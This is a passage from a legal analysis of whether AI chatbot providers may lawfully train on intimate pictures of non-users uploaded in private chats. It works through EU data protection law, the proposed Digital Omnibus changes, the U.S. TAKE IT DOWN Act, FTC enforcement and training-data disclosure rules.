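A photograph of Hannah having sex would clearly fall under this rule. A nude portrait is less certain, but what Tom writes alongside it could bring his message under the rule. If he adds that she lost interest in sex after starting antidepressants, his message contains information about her sex life and her health. He can't give explicit consent on her behalf.

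The EDPB also quotes a strict rule on mixed data from the same Meta judgment. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them during collection, the law prohibits using the whole set "if it contains at least one sensitive data item" and no exception applies. Taken literally, this could mean that Tom's message makes it unlawful to process a batch of a million mostly ordinary chats. A provider could reply that its filters remove such messages before training, but the court referred to the moment of collection.

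The EDPB's opinion restates these rules but does not analyse how they apply to AI models. It therefore leaves open whether a company that relies on imperfect filters has complied, which is the hardest legal question about intimate chats.

### Deleting the picture after training

Under the GDPR, a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose for the data requires. The law sets no number of days, so providers choose their own periods, which run from 30 days to several years. Hannah can also ask a company to erase data about her, no matter who supplied it.

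She would have trouble using that right. If she suspects Tom and names him in her request, the provider can't simply tell her what is in his private chats, because he has rights too. If it has already separated the training copy from Tom's account, it may not be able to find the picture by searching for his name. If Hannah still has the picture, she could send the provider a copy or a perceptual hash of it to compare with its stored uploads.

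Once a provider has trained on someone's intimate picture, that person's rights depend partly on whether the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely both that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data and that ordinary questions would bring such data out. Regulators must judge each model separately and consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. A model that stores numbers instead of pictures isn't automatically anonymous, because the numbers may still preserve information about a person.

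Experiments on text suggest that something that appears only once in a model's training data is very hard to detect in the model, let alone extract, so Hannah's picture alone probably wouldn't stop a model from being anonymous. But the test for anonymity covers everyone in the training data. If the model can reproduce the details of one man who pasted the same paragraph into dozens of chats, it isn't anonymous, and the GDPR still applies to it.

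A regulator can fine a company that trained a model unlawfully, or make it erase the data concerned. If the company can't erase only that data, the regulator can order it to erase the entire dataset or even the model, as long as the order is proportionate. Retraining the model may be enough. A business that builds an app on another company's model also has to check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully, particularly if a regulator or court has already found a violation.

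If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the EDPB thinks that illegal training should not make its later use unlawful. A provider could therefore train on Hannah's picture illegally and keep the model, as long as it could prove that the model revealed nothing about her or anyone else. That is defensible, since the model would no longer threaten her privacy. But the main penalty for training on intimate pictures would then be a fine, which a large company may be able to afford.

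### How the EU may change these rules

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* summarises a clause that would let companies rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI, subject to certain conditions. It also describes a narrower definition of personal data, which would exclude pseudonymised data (data in which codes replace direct identifiers, such as names) for a company that can't identify the people concerned.

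The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, then rejected the AI clause in an April 2026 draft that Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated as final. The clause was still missing from the May draft, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council restored it on 21 October, when it settled the negotiating position announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026).

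| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests as a basis for AI | Add an explicit clause | Drop the clause | Restore it, with safeguards and a right to object |
| Definition of personal data | Narrow it | Leave it unchanged | Leave it unchanged, but add a rule on pseudonymised data |
| Standards for pseudonymised data | Commission may set criteria | Remove that power | EDPB to explain what companies must do |

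None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission.

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much the AI clause would change. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues in *AI* (2026) that companies could use nearly any personal data they hold, including old chats and data about people who, like Hannah, were never their customers.

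In *Digital Regulation*, the law firm Osborne Clarke reads the Commission's earlier version of the clause much more narrowly, as establishing only that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. A company would still have to show that it needed the data and that its interest outweighed other people's. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) finds that the Council's version also keeps this balancing test. On this reading, noyb exaggerates the legal change, since the provider would still have to justify using Hannah's picture. But noyb is probably right that companies would treat the clause as permission and leave it to regulators to object.

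The Council's new exception for sensitive data matters more to Hannah. As Cornelißen describes it, such data may appear in training material only incidentally, not because a company set out to collect them. A company that finds any must delete them or, where that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

This would replace a prohibition that is nearly impossible to obey with a duty that a company could meet. If the provider's filter found Hannah's picture, the provider would have to remove it. But a company could avoid this duty by not searching, so the rule would work only if regulators also required a serious search. It is also debatable whether intimate material in chats is "incidental", because many people use chatbots for sexual stories and medical questions, and a provider that trains on chats knows it will receive such material.

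The rule on pseudonymised data might help a company that buys a dataset and can't identify anyone in it. It probably doesn't help a contractor who labels pictures for the provider because, as Cornelißen notes, anyone processing data on another's behalf remains under the GDPR. It probably doesn't help much with Hannah's picture either, since removing Tom's name from the file doesn't disguise her face.

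Sources differ on whether Germany supported the Council's position. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, whereas noyb counts Germany among the supporters. Both could be partly right, because the German objections Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training.

### Does America's 48-hour removal rule cover private chats?

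The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires covered platforms to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the U.S. consumer-protection agency, has enforced these duties since May 2026 and tells platforms to accept requests from people without accounts. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

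The duty applies only to a picture "published on the covered platform" without consent, and the Act doesn't define publishing. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) suggests that sending an image to one other person might not count under the word's ordinary meaning. It also notes that a federal court treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing activity under a different law, and that the appeals court upheld that decision on other grounds.

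The Act's definition of a platform also leaves it unclear whether chatbots are covered. The definition includes services that "primarily" provide a forum for content from users, including messages, and the FTC expects messaging services to comply. Lawyers at ZwillGen note that the Act doesn't exempt end-to-end encrypted platforms, so a service isn't exempt just because its messages are private. An article in the National Law Review raises the possibility that the definition also covers cloud computing.

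Still, no one else is in Tom's chat, and the chatbot's main purpose is to answer him, not to show his picture to other people. A court would probably decide that he hasn't published anything, and that Hannah can't use the 48-hour rule.

But if Tom created a public link to the conversation, the picture would be published. Hannah could then demand its removal if the chatbot counted as a covered platform. She could also argue that an identical copy in the training data must be removed, since the Act's rule on copies isn't limited to published ones. The Act wouldn't require retraining, because a model's weights are not an identical copy of the picture.

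Before enforcement began, the FTC's chairman wrote to major platforms about their obligations. Digital Watch's *FTC begins TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement* lists 15 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X, which offer chatbots but also run social networks or messaging services. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. This suggests that chatbots weren't the FTC's priority, though it doesn't prove that the FTC considers them exempt.

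The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly publish such a picture, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Under the Act, Hannah didn't consent to publication by sending Tom the picture. A private upload probably doesn't count as publication, and courts tend to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

Hannah may have a better claim under a 2022 federal law that lets people sue anyone who discloses their intimate pictures without consent. The law counts transferring a picture as disclosure, so Tom's upload could qualify. She might also argue that the provider disclosed the picture by showing it to a contractor, but she would have to prove that the provider knew or recklessly ignored that she hadn't consented. To bring either claim, she would first have to learn about the chat.

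### What if Tom asks for a new picture?

Suppose Tom instead uploads a holiday photograph of Hannah in a coat and asks the chatbot to undress her. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act's criminal provisions refer to "digital forgeries", while its removal section refers only to "intimate visual depictions". A court could conclude that platforms need not remove fakes. The FTC tells platforms that they must. That is the more natural reading, because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate depiction.

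According to Mai and colleagues, Minnesota prohibits the owner of a website or other service from letting users undress an identifiable person in an image. England and Wales punish the person who creates such a picture, and since 2026 also make it an offence to create or supply a generator designed to produce them. Creating the picture is therefore legally risky even if nobody publishes it. None of these rules covers whether the provider may train on the holiday photograph or on Tom's request.

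Britain's Online Safety Act requires user-to-user and search services to take down illegal intimate pictures once they know about them. A chatbot that talks privately with one person doesn't fit either kind of service well.

### What can the FTC do about the training?

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and has used that power to make a company delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever. The agency alleged that Everalbum kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them, and misled users about facial recognition. The company had to delete those photographs and any facial-recognition models it had built with users' photographs.

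Amazon reached a milder settlement over its voice assistant, Alexa. In 2023 the government alleged that the company had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and had not properly honoured parents' deletion requests. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain recordings and stop improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete. It didn't have to destroy Alexa's existing models.

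Both cases are good precedents for Tom if the provider promised not to train on deleted chats and then trained on his anyway. They help Hannah less, because the provider never promised her anything. A provider that openly trains on chats, follows its own policy and honours opt-outs hasn't deceived its users.

The FTC could instead argue that training on her picture is unfair, which doesn't require a broken promise. The closest precedent is a 2018 case against Emp Media, in which the agency alleged that disclosing people's intimate images without consent broke the law. The FTC (2026) cited the case in a warning letter to services it suspected of ignoring the 48-hour rule. The Emp Media case involved public disclosure, so applying it to training would be a big step unless the model began to reproduce the picture.

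Children get more protection only if they are under 13. The FTC amended its rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 2025, and most companies had to comply by April 2026. A service must have a written retention policy and may keep a child's data only as long as it reasonably needs them for the purpose for which it collected them, never indefinitely. It also needs a parent's separate consent before giving the data to another company, unless the service depends on sharing them. The FTC has stated that training AI doesn't qualify for that exception.

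The rule applies to services aimed at children and to those that know a user is under 13. OpenAI says its services aren't meant for children that young and that it will delete their data where appropriate. The rule is therefore likely to matter most to makers of toys and children's apps built on a chatbot model. It doesn't cover a fifteen-year-old who uploads a former girlfriend's picture, but if the picture is sexually explicit and she is his age, it is child sexual abuse material and criminal law applies.

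State privacy law also leaves a gap for Hannah. California's general privacy law lets consumers ask a business to delete only the personal information it collected from them, and the provider collected this picture from Tom. The GDPR's right to erasure has no such limit, so it is much more useful to people who appear in other people's chats.

### What must companies disclose about training?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The duty began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. In the Commission's template, companies report whether they trained on people's interactions with the model and whether they used data from their other products. They also describe in general terms how they kept illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, out of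 the training data.

Those questions help regulators and journalists more than they help Hannah. If a company says it trained on user data, she learns that a picture in a chat might have reached the model, but not whether hers did. The company's account of how it removes illegal content may not cover her picture, because a nude photograph of an adult is lawful in most circumstances and nothing in the file shows that she objected. The template has no question about how the company handles lawful intimate material.

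California's training-data law requires high-level summaries of training datasets, which must state whether the datasets contain personal information. Any company that trains on chats would find it hard to claim that its datasets contain none.

Both laws could better inform the public by requiring companies to publish figures, including how many deletion requests they received from people who were not their users. These figures wouldn't expose any chats or reveal much about how the model works.

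### Is existing law enough?

The best argument for leaving the law alone is that broad rules can deal with products legislators haven't imagined, while a new statute on chatbots might be out of date before the first case. In Europe, the GDPR already protects people who never used a service, prohibits most uses of data about health and sex life, and lets regulators order the deletion of a dataset or a model. The EU's data protection bodies concluded in February 2026 that the GDPR didn't need a new AI clause, according to slides titled *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In the United States, the FTC made Everalbum delete its models under a law written long before modern AI.

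However, nearly all of these protections start with a complaint from someone who knows what happened. Hannah doesn't know, and Tom has no reason to tell her. Regulators could investigate without a complaint, but they would need access to private chats to find pictures like hers. The European prohibition is also so broad that a company training on ordinary chats can hardly avoid breaking it, which gives regulators a reason to overlook violations. In the United States the problem is more basic, because the law restricts publishing her picture much more clearly than training on it.

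The case against existing law is stronger for Hannah than for Tom, at least in America. Tom can opt out, delete his chat and complain if the provider breaks its promises. A rule that doesn't depend on Hannah acting would help her, such as one requiring providers to leave intimate pictures of recognisable people out of training data unless they have good evidence that those people agreed.

Such a rule would be a small burden on providers, because they can train on ordinary photographs instead. They would need software to detect nudity in uploads, which some already use for safety reasons. The software would miss some nude pictures and flag some medical ones by mistake. If providers excluded all flagged pictures from training, nobody would need to open them, and a false alarm would not harm the user.
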